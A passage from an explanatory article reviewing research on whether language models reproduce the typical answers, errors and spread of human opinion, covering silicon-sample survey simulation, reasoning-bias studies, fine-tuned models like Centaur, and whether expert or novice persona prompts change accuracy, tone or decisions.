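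The comparison is weakened by a difference in method. Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from next-token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. When they used next-token probabilities for the tuned models too, those models scored much lower, often far below zero. A tuned model can thus state fairly well how a population divides while its own choices look nothing like that population's. Whether a study asks the model to predict or to choose determines which of these it measures.

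Even the top models simulated some populations poorly. They often did worse than an even spread of answers on questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because post-training discourages such answers. However, later training does not have to narrow a model's range of answers. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments, scored 8.5, up from its base model's 1.2, and kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement. The ordinary tuned version scored 16.6 by doing well where people agree.

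### Training on answers that can be checked

For a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program with tests, a computer can supply the reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so human taste does not affect the score. If 60 per cent of people make the same mistake and 40 per cent are right, training a model that reproduces those shares with this reward and a β of 0.1 raises the right answer's share from 40 to more than 99.9 per cent. Training on checked answers can therefore correct an error that most people make, whereas a low temperature would make the model repeat it more often.

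The starting model still matters because the formula multiplies its probabilities. With a β of 0.1, an answer the model would give once in a million attempts rises only to about 2 per cent, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A correct answer also has to come up during training before it can be rewarded. Rewarding the final answer does not require the model to reach it the way a person would.

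One way to test whether models stop resembling people is to see whether they still make people's intuitive errors. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 150 short mathematical puzzles, and gave each of 455 people a random selection of them. They wrote new versions of well-known puzzles so that models could not simply recall the published solutions. One puzzle asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The intuitive answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

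The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. As the models grew, they began to give the intuitive but wrong answer that people tend to give. The table shows how later models answered.

| Respondent | Correct (%) | Intuitive but wrong (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

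Text-davinci-003 was run at temperature zero, so it always gave its typical answer, which exaggerates a common mistake. Its 80 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean that it was more intuitive than people.

The same pattern appeared in 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. The share of correct responses rose from 18 per cent for text-davinci-003 to 88 per cent for ChatGPT-4.

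An earlier preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), found intuitive errors in models from other developers too, including BLOOM, at a rate of 56 per cent, and LLaMA, at 63 per cent. It also shows that weak arithmetic did not cause the errors. When the researchers removed the misleading phrase "more than" from one type of puzzle, text-davinci-003 solved every one.

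Writing out the steps explains part of the later improvement. ChatGPT-4 usually did this, but it still solved 88 per cent of the puzzles when the researchers made it answer immediately. They could only speculate about the rest of the improvement, since OpenAI had published little about the training. The newer models may have seen many similar puzzles or received better human feedback. Human feedback alone can't have been enough, because text-davinci-003 had also received it. The study is therefore consistent with the idea that rewarding correct answers removes human errors, but it did not test that idea.

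A model can do badly on a reasoning test without making the mistakes people typically make, which complicates the account of models moving from human error to correct reasoning. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most wrong answers by models of the same period did not match the known human biases. GPT-3.5 came closest, with a human-like bias in 21.7 per cent of its responses.

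*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested later versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a logic task testing whether people look only for confirming evidence, the models were significantly more accurate than the human participants in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about how common certain kinds of words are, they made errors like those of people who judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Both tasks have correct answers, so models can reproduce a human error even when the answer can be checked.

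ChatGPT-4 solved 96 per cent of the puzzles and people solved 38 per cent, so the model was better than average at them. The result doesn't show whether it was as good as an expert, because the puzzles are too easy to distinguish an expert from a careful amateur and nobody measured how well experts do.

### Judgements with no agreed answer

What counts as correct can depend on purpose, even for the question about Moses. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a model should point out the mistake or, as people tend to do, overlook it and answer what the speaker evidently meant. When a question has no answer key, developers have to rely on human preferences again, and a reward based on those preferences does not push a model beyond what the raters value. Habits learned on checkable problems might still affect how a model approaches such questions.

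Models that beat the public on puzzles may still evaluate decisions much as the public does. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* compared how people and ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated decisions made by careful thought or by intuition. Both models had beaten the public on puzzles, but their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The paper suggests that the models learned their preference for careful thought from human text. But experts did not take part, so the ratings can't show whether the models resemble experts or the general public more closely.

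*SimBench* also gives little evidence that skill at solving problems carries over to predicting people. Letting models reason more made hardly any difference: Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics, and with so few models the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the predictions too rational, because people often rely on rules of thumb.

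Training for correctness may change how models handle questions it doesn't cover. The leading models in *SimBench* predicted people's stated attitudes better than their choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a model can differ from the public even when no answer is marked as correct. The difference might bring it closer to people who have thought hard about such dilemmas, or it might only reflect what raters found acceptable. Telling which would require answers to the same dilemmas from moral philosophers or other specialists, and *SimBench* doesn't include them.

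## Simulating populations in surveys and experiments

Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists have begun to ask language models survey questions instead of people, because human surveys are slow and expensive and fewer people agree to take part than before. Researchers call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. They can use these samples to test directly whether models behave like average people, since a real population has often answered the same questions.

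### How silicon sampling works

Researchers usually begin with a survey that records people's characteristics and answers. They turn each respondent's characteristics into a persona prompt, add a question with its answer options, and record the model's choice. They repeat this for every respondent and question, then compare the simulated answers with the real ones. If they don't have individual records, they can use census tables to draw personas in proportion to each group's share of the population.

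In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave language models an American's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and asked for a single answer. When they reversed the order of the options, which should be irrelevant, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about 10 per cent of their answers, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when the same prompt was run again.

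The method goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who found that a model with demographic descriptions in its prompt could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Aher and colleagues (2023) extended it to experiments and reproduced several established findings. They also found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated crowds correctly answer factual questions that real crowds get wrong. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then showed that plausible averages can conceal other errors. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) summarises their critique, reporting that synthetic answers varied too little, reversed some statistical relationships and were not stable over time.

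### What the measures can miss

No single number shows whether a simulated population resembles a real one. The table lists the usual measures and, for each, an error that can remain when the result looks good.

| Measure | Calculation | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | Simulated mean minus human mean, often divided by the human standard deviation | Too little variation |
| Distance between distributions | Total variation or Wasserstein distance for each question | Answers assigned to the wrong people |
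| Ratio of spread | Simulated standard deviation (or variance) divided by the human one | A wrong mean |
| Individual accuracy | Share of simulated answers that match the person's own | No advantage over a trivial rule |
| Effect size | Difference between treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation | Answers too high or too low in both groups |

Some studies compare standard deviations and others compare variances, which are their squares, so their ratios of spread can't be compared directly. If the standard deviation of a model's answers is 70 per cent of the human standard deviation, the variance is 49 per cent of the human variance.

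Lost variation also distorts effect sizes. The usual measure for experiments is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of treated group − mean of untreated group) / standard deviation

If an advertisement raises people's average rating by 0.3 points and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size d is 0.2. A simulation that reproduces the 0.3-point increase but whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5 gives a d of 0.6, three times the human value.

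### Predicting individual people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer talked to each for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant from different kinds of information. The table shows how often the simulations matched participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

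| Source of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4 |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3 |
| Model with interview | 69.4 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Same participants two weeks later | 79.5 |

Given only demographics, the model did barely better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. In a subset of 200 people, its simulations matched the answers it gave by default, with no personal information, in 75 per cent of cases, and the real person's answers in 61 per cent.

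Studies sometimes divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, because a model cannot be expected to predict answers that people change. On this measure, the interview-based simulations score 87 per cent, but simply predicting the most common answer scores 75 per cent.

Chen and colleagues compared four language models, the two Claude models and two versions of Llama, with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given set of demographics. On ten American attitude questions, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and none of the language models did better. A logistic regression was right 62.2 per cent of the time. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time and the language models only 17.0 to 24.9 per cent when they gave single answers.

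This comparison favours the table in one respect, because the table is built from thousands of real answers to the question it is used to predict. Nobody can build such a table for a question that people have not been asked in a survey, and a simulation would be most useful for those questions. But if the human answers exist, there is little reason to use a language model instead of a table that is easy to make and more accurate.

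### Where models miss the centre

The models in Chen and colleagues' study described whole populations much better than individuals. The study measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Americans, the models' results diverged from the human ones by 0.011 to 0.023 when the models wrote out a probability for each option, and by 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. Single answers were much further off on the World Values Survey, at 0.23 to 0.38. But many of that survey's questions use ten-point scales, so the larger error is not necessarily due to weaker knowledge of other countries.

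Simulated averages can be substantially wrong even for Americans. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average answer from demographic personas differed from the human average by 0.31 human standard deviations, or nearly 0.4 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. Adding the interview and survey answers roughly halved the error, to 0.16 standard deviations.

The models did worse in a study of policy choices in Latin America and France. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families then chose between the same pairs. Across nine models and three temperatures, their choices matched those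 of the Chilean participants 51.0 to 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random choice.

In a smaller held-out set of Chilean decisions, the models matched people's choices 53.0 to 61.4 per cent of the time. A rule based only on each proposal's popularity among other Chileans reached 67.9 per cent. A model that reliably gave the typical Chilean answer would have scored about as well as that rule, so these models evidently failed to reliably predict either the typical answer or individual people's answers.

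Part of the problem was that the prompt gave a person's political position as a number without explaining the scale. In Chile, Qwen3-32B often put the left and right on the wrong sides of a proposal, and the correlation between its left–right divisions and the human ones was −0.44. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to 0.41, but the share of matching choices rose by only 4.2 percentage points, averaged over both orders of the proposals. A simulation can therefore show a recognisable political divide and still get most differences between individuals wrong.

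### How much variation is lost

One of the most consistent findings in this literature is that simulated answers vary less than human ones. Özkan cites a large study of "digital twins", simulations of particular people, in which the simulated answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues used demographic personas and found that the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the human value, although the older GPT-4o had shown little of this reduction.

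Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured variation across choices instead of question by question. They fitted a statistical model that places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who make similar choices close together. In their main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the human variance, so the simulated publics occupied a small part of the human map. The exact percentages depend on how the map is drawn, but the variance was below the human level in all 270 synthetic maps they fitted from different starting points.

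Özkan's experiment shows how simulated populations lose variation. He wrote personas from the answers of 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey and had groups of 40 personas choose among several responses to a scenario. On average, 69 per cent of a group chose the same option. When Özkan instead asked the model directly how the population would divide, it assigned only 36 per cent to the option it rated most common. Choices were most concentrated when one option seemed rational or correct, but the concentration also occurred with food preferences.

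Those two figures come from the same model, so they show that its answers are inconsistent but not which figure is closer to Turkish opinion. A test on a past national election could be checked against the real result. The individual personas correctly picked the largest party but gave it 88.0 per cent of the vote, when it had won 42.6 per cent.

Models can lose variation overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups. Total variance is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them, and models tend to inflate the variance between groups and shrink the variance within them. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. A company that used Sonnet 4.6's single answers to find the group with the strongest attitude would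 have chosen the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same pattern with newer models. Political scientists have long known that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged hold ideologically consistent views. The simulated citizens were more consistent than real ones. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their opinions. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model in the study, was the most extreme on every statistic.

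Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. Özkan varied it from 0.3 to 1.3, and the standard deviation stayed at about half the human value. Where randomness does weaken the excessive correlations, it does so by making each simulated person inconsistent. Real people differ from one another in stable ways and mostly repeat their answers when asked again, whereas the usual ways of adding variety reduced the consistency of Qwen's simulated people to 33 to 59 per cent of the human level over ten days.

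Checking one question at a time can also miss combinations of answers that no real person gives. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For every human respondent, they found the most similar simulated one and measured the distance between their full sets of answers. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation covers worst, by the 95th percentile of the distances between each human and the nearest other human. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

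On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently, in proportion to the share of people who gave it, scored 1.16. A Gaussian copula, which also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions, scored 1.04. The researchers fitted both methods to the same people they used for scoring, so the methods serve more as benchmarks than as competitors to the models.

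A fairer comparison between a statistical model and language models produced a near tie. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted a copula to the answers of 163 people and tested it on others, where it scored 0.824 on a combined measure of survey quality. The best language model scored 0.814. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found that this difference was within the noise, and that samples of 100 were too small to distinguish the best models from real respondents. A language model that only equals the copula adds little when human answers are already available to fit one.

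### Simulated crowds that know too much

Recent simulations still show hyper-accuracy. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated respondents to a survey on retirement. Personas with seven demographic details almost always answered financial-literacy questions correctly, without the errors and "don't know" answers of real respondents. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers to the prompt brought the simulated distributions 29 per cent closer to the human ones on average, but some hyper-accuracy remained.

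Park and colleagues found a related distortion in games played for real money, such as one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. People often give up money that a purely self-interested player would keep. The simulations' choices were closer than people's to the one that maximises earnings, and adding interviews did not correct this. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics missed a participant's choice by 0.27 on average, and those based on interviews and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

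Training on checkable answers would explain the models' near-perfect financial literacy, but neither study tested this explanation. It may not extend to selfish choices in a sharing game, which are not "correct" in the same sense.

These findings suggest that models are average in only some senses. When given a short demographic description, current models often give something close to the typical American answer, and their group means are roughly right. However, they do not reproduce the spread of a population's answers when each simulated person answers separately. They also know more facts than the people they represent, so a simulated public can be a poor guide to the mistakes real people will make.

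### Reproducing experimental effects

Simulated experiments get the direction of an effect right more often than its size. Hoq and Weninger cite replications by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects in psychology. It reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

In one experiment on political headlines, some participants saw a label rating each headline's credibility. After allowing for political affiliation, the labels explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy ratings. The figure was similar in GPT-5.2's simulated responses, at 0.2 per cent, but reached 16.8 per cent in those of the small Llama 3.2 model. Researchers using any of the three models tested would have concluded that the labels have an effect, but with Llama they would have overestimated its size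 more than fiftyfold.

In the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.92 when the prompts included interviews and survey answers. But the simulated effects were too large by a median factor of 4.9, or 8.2 when the prompts included only demographics. The narrower spread of simulated answers probably explains only part of this. A standard deviation at 70 per cent of the human value would inflate d by a factor of only 1.4, so the model also seems to exaggerate people's responses to the treatments.

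Researchers use expected effect sizes to decide how many participants to recruit, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (d). A researcher who relied on an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed.

Simulations can also produce effects not found in people. One of the five experiments had no significant effect in people (d = 0.04), but the demographic personas showed a significant one (d = 0.23). Özkan cites earlier work in which 68 to 83 per cent of effects that were absent in people became significant in synthetic data. Simulated samples are therefore more useful for ranking likely effects than for deciding whether a small effect is real.

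### Calibration and direct prediction

Calibration adjusts simulated answers to match known human totals. For example, if 30 per cent of people support a policy but 50 per cent of simulated respondents do, the researcher changes some of the simulated answers until the shares match. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test, this improved the six models' scores on the World Values Survey to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than unconnected random answers but still worse than the copula. Calibration corrects the share of each answer but cannot add differences between people that are missing from the simulation.

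Bang and colleagues therefore added stable differences before calibrating. They gave each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and some disagreements with its own party, and drew these at random rather than from the corresponding person's answers. They also made each persona answer more consistently, then matched the totals within each party. On one survey, Qwen's simulated people were 95 per cent as consistent as humans, and the correlations between unrelated issues fell to nearly the human level. The errors were still larger than those between two human samples, and the method only partly helped GPT-6.1-Sol.

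Another remedy is to ask the model for the distribution of a group's answers instead of simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini, 84 political questions and 20 demographic groups. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked the model either to answer 20 times as a member of the group or to state once how the group's answers would divide.

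The direct predictions were closer to the human distribution than the individual answers were in 77.3 per cent of cases, and their means were more accurate in 72.7 per cent. The standard deviation of the individual answers was 0.423 too small on average, while the standard deviation of the direct predictions was only 0.042 too large. However, the model's training data extended past the survey's publication, so it may have included some of the results.

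When Özkan tested direct prediction on the Turkish election, the model's stated vote shares had a total variation distance of only 0.051 from the official result. But the result was widely known before the model's training ended, and Özkan attributes the accuracy to recall. On survey questions, he found that direct prediction overcorrected the spread of answers in three families of models, raising standard deviations from 40–56 per cent of the human value to 126–137 per cent. An adjustment that kept the mean fixed removed much of the excess. Direct prediction describes the group better, but it yields no simulated individuals to follow through a conversation or a series of decisions.

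### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning on human data can teach a model the errors and disagreements that ordinary post-training leaves out. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Opus 5.5, on other participants' interviews and their answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Across eight measures of distortion, the fine-tuned model closed a median of 69 per cent of the gap between demographic personas and people, compared with 53.5 per cent for Opus 5.5 when given the same kind of personal information. Fine-tuning with demographics alone achieved only 62.2 per cent accuracy.

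The fine-tuned model still did not play the economic games like a person. It gave the same answer for nearly everyone and was too generous, whereas the prompted model had been too selfish. This lowered the average error to 0.24, which is more than the 0.21 by which people's own answers differed over two weeks.

The gains from training on survey data may not extend to new topics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a survey-trained model small enough to run on a laptop. On new questions from kinds of survey it had seen in training, its total variation distance from the human answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model (lower is closer). On questions outside those surveys, its distance was 0.047, compared with 0.037 and 0.033 for two larger commercial models. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM generated social science* (2026)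 found on seven data sets that models reduce varied populations to a few simplified types, and reports preliminary evidence that specialised training improves realism.

Centaur, the fine-tuned Llama model from the *SimBench* comparison, is the most ambitious attempt to train a model on human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *Centaur* (2024). Pirolli and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that it was trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that it predicted behaviour better than the specialised models for each task. They object that it models behaviour without cognition. This objection is not decisive for simulation, which requires a model to behave like participants but not to explain their behaviour.

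*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur often fails this requirement. The criticism rests on the difference between predicting a person's next choice and producing a whole series of choices. If someone makes 100 choices between two options and switches once, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But when the rule is used to generate the whole series, it never switches.

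The researchers ran Centaur on its own in three tasks. In one, two options paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. Some runs of Centaur never adapted. The ordinary Llama model predicted choices less well but came closer to adapting as expected. The researchers used a standard learning model as the benchmark in this task, rather than people, although people are known to switch after several rounds.

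Human data supported the criticism in the other two tasks. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have many choices left. Centaur did not reproduce this, although the task was in its training data. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people when the hidden rule changed. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) raises a separate doubt about whether Centaur understands its instructions or relies on superficial statistical cues.

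Three tasks are few compared with 160, and a later paper defends a narrower use of Centaur. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulations to look for theories of how people choose between options with several attributes, and found that theories discovered this way can hold for real people. The paper gives plausible reasons for the success: the task closely resembled one in the training data, participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. Those conditions avoid the long sequences in which Centaur's behaviour becomes less like human behaviour. The paper recommends returning to human participants as a task moves further from the training data.

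## Whether a prompt can make a model act as an expert or a novice

Persona prompts can name a profession or skill level as well as an age or political party. People often open a request with "You are an expert in", hoping for a better answer, and developers of teaching software ask models to play struggling pupils. Such a prompt might change a model's tone (its wording, level of detail and format), its accuracy (the share of questions with known answers that it gets right) or its decisions (the choices it makes where people reasonably differ). A model told to answer as a cardiologist could use more medical terms, diagnose more cases correctly or send more patients to hospital, and any of these changes could occur without the others.

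Prompting a model to act as an expert might make it more accurate, because a base model infers from the context how skilled the author is. But most people use post-trained models, and post-training already pushes these towards correct answers whatever persona the prompt assigns. An expert prompt also adds no facts, so it can raise accuracy only if the model would otherwise have answered below its ability.

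### Expert prompts and accuracy

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence in favour of expert prompts. They tested Vicuna-13B and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were a certain kind of expert. On average, the models did best as experts in the subject of the question, worse as experts in neighbouring subjects and worst as experts in unrelated ones.

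This ranking only compares personas with one another, so it would look the same if being an expert in the wrong subject lowered accuracy and being an expert in the right one left it unchanged. The study had no condition without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues later noted in *Principled Personas* (2025). The closest it had was a set of neutral personas, such as "average student". With these, ChatGPT did about as well as it did as an expert in a neighbouring subject.

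Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, a prompt with no role. The revised version tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role significantly improved accuracy over the control, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that did not.

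Picking the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but this is weak evidence that personas help. If each role had an independent 5 per cent chance of guessing the right answer, the chance that at least one of 162 did so would be above 99.9 per cent. When the researchers tried to pick the role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

In a broader test, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families 27 tasks, containing 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37 per cent of tasks when the prompt named a moderately specialised expert for each question. When the prompt named a very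 specialised expert, Gemma 2 27B got significantly worse on 22 per cent of tasks and improved on half as many.

The average gains were small. Narrowing the expert's specialty, for example from "history" to "ancient history" to "Minoan civilization", added 0.8 percentage points per step. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one to the right one added 0.2 points per step.

Irrelevant details in a prompt could affect accuracy more than expertise did. The researchers told the models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. That figure uses the most harmful of twelve names or six colours on each task, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour. Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute small gains from an expert prompt to the expertise.

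Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) provide the clearest evidence of harm in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a study of six open models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a minimal expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. They suggest that the persona makes the model draw on its training in following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In one example without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

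The studies differ on whether expert prompts usually have no effect or usually do some harm, possibly because they used different models and wording. None found a dependable improvement. The models they tested were released up to about early 2025, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is uncertain.

### Expert tone

Prompts have a more consistent effect on how an answer reads. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing which prompt had produced each one.

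| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Expert role matched to the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The expert prompts made answers seem deeper but less clear, and hardly changed their accuracy. The differences nearly cancelled out when averaged over all six qualities the judge scored. The matched role raised the score slightly when people wanted advice (from 4.38 with no role to 4.40) and lowered it more when they wanted an explanation (from 4.44 to 4.32).

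This evidence is fairly weak because it rests on one small model and one automatic judge. The role prompts also produced longer answers with more caveats and technical terms, which a judge can easily mistake for depth. Still, Hu and colleagues found a similar division in their study of expert personas when a model scored open-ended answers out of ten. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, where they mainly gave the answers a clearer structure. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, where the program has to be right.

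### How far a persona can predict decisions

Prompts can change a model's decisions. In the same study, giving models a "safety monitor" persona raised their refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. But that prompt more or less states the desired decision, whereas with a prompt that specifies only who is deciding, the model has to infer what such a person would do.

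Salewski and colleagues tested this with age. Vicuna-13B played a game with two options whose average payoffs it did not know, making ten choices per game and seeing the result of each. A player has to balance trying the less familiar option against repeating the one that has paid better. The researchers separated these tendencies with the equation:

P(option 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

Here V is the difference between the options' estimated payoffs, U is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ turns the total into a probability. A player with a high β₁ tends to choose the option with the higher estimated payoff, and one with a high β₂ tends to choose the option it is less certain about. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, β₁ rose, β₂ fell and the model earned more. From 20 to 60, age had no significant effect on earnings.

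Psychologists have found that children explore more than adults, so the persona shifted the model's decisions in the right direction. However, the experiment did not compare the model with children playing the same game, so the size of the shift could still be badly wrong.

A persona can also fail because the people who fit it do not behave alike. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit in human data before testing any model. They took ten sets of ratings in which people had judged, for instance, how toxic or polite a text was, and used regression to find how much of the variation the raters' characteristics explained:

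R² = variation explained by the characteristics / total variation

In most sets, personas explained between 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the variation, and in one they explained only 0.5 per cent. If a persona explains 10 per cent of the variation, knowing it reduces the typical prediction error by only about 5 per cent, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. The texts explained far more. By contrast, the characteristics in an American election survey explained 72 per cent of the variation in presidential votes, partly because they included political attitudes.

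The models did about as well as these limits would suggest. Adding the rater's persona to the prompt improved predictions modestly on average but made some models worse. GPT-4's predictions, for example, explained 56 per cent of the variation in toxicity ratings without the persona and 53 per cent with it. On questions from the election survey, the best large open model captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression fitted to the human answers could explain. Where the characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation, adding the persona often did not help.

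Hu and Collier studied demographic traits and attitudes, not professional skill, so their figures do not apply directly to experts, but their method does. A researcher can measure how much generals disagree about a crisis before running a simulation. If they disagree widely, a model cannot predict what a particular general would do from the word "general" in a prompt.

### Detailed personas that become more alike

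Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that trying to fix this by describing each person more fully can backfire. They began with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each stage, they asked the personas the same questions about preferences, recorded the model's internal activity while it answered, and calculated the average distance between personas.

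In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance between two personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as traits were added. It should have grown or at least held steady, because each added trait gives the personas another way to differ. Two other models showed similar declines, and the researchers report that longer prompts alone do not explain them.

Distance between patterns of internal activity does not directly measure difference in behaviour, but the behavioural tests supported the same conclusion. Demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data did not tend to disagree in the simulations. For GPT-4o's ratings of websites, the correlation between human and simulated disagreement was −0.37. In a set of marketing tasks, personas specifying only age and gender predicted people's responses with 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.7 per cent for detailed customer profiles written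 by a model and 50.7 per cent for profiles defined by experts.

This seems to contradict the study by Park and colleagues, in which two-hour interviews made simulations of individuals considerably more accurate. The kind of detail probably explains the difference. An interview records what a particular person said, whereas a customer profile describes a type of person, and a model may give that type the same stock behaviour each time. A long fictional biography of an expert would have the same problem as the customer profile.

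### Simulated novices and students

Asking a model to perform below its ability is a different task from asking it to do its best. Software developers want simulated beginners to test tutoring programs, and trainee teachers could practise teaching these beginners. A useful simulated pupil has to fail about as often as real pupils do and make the same mistakes.

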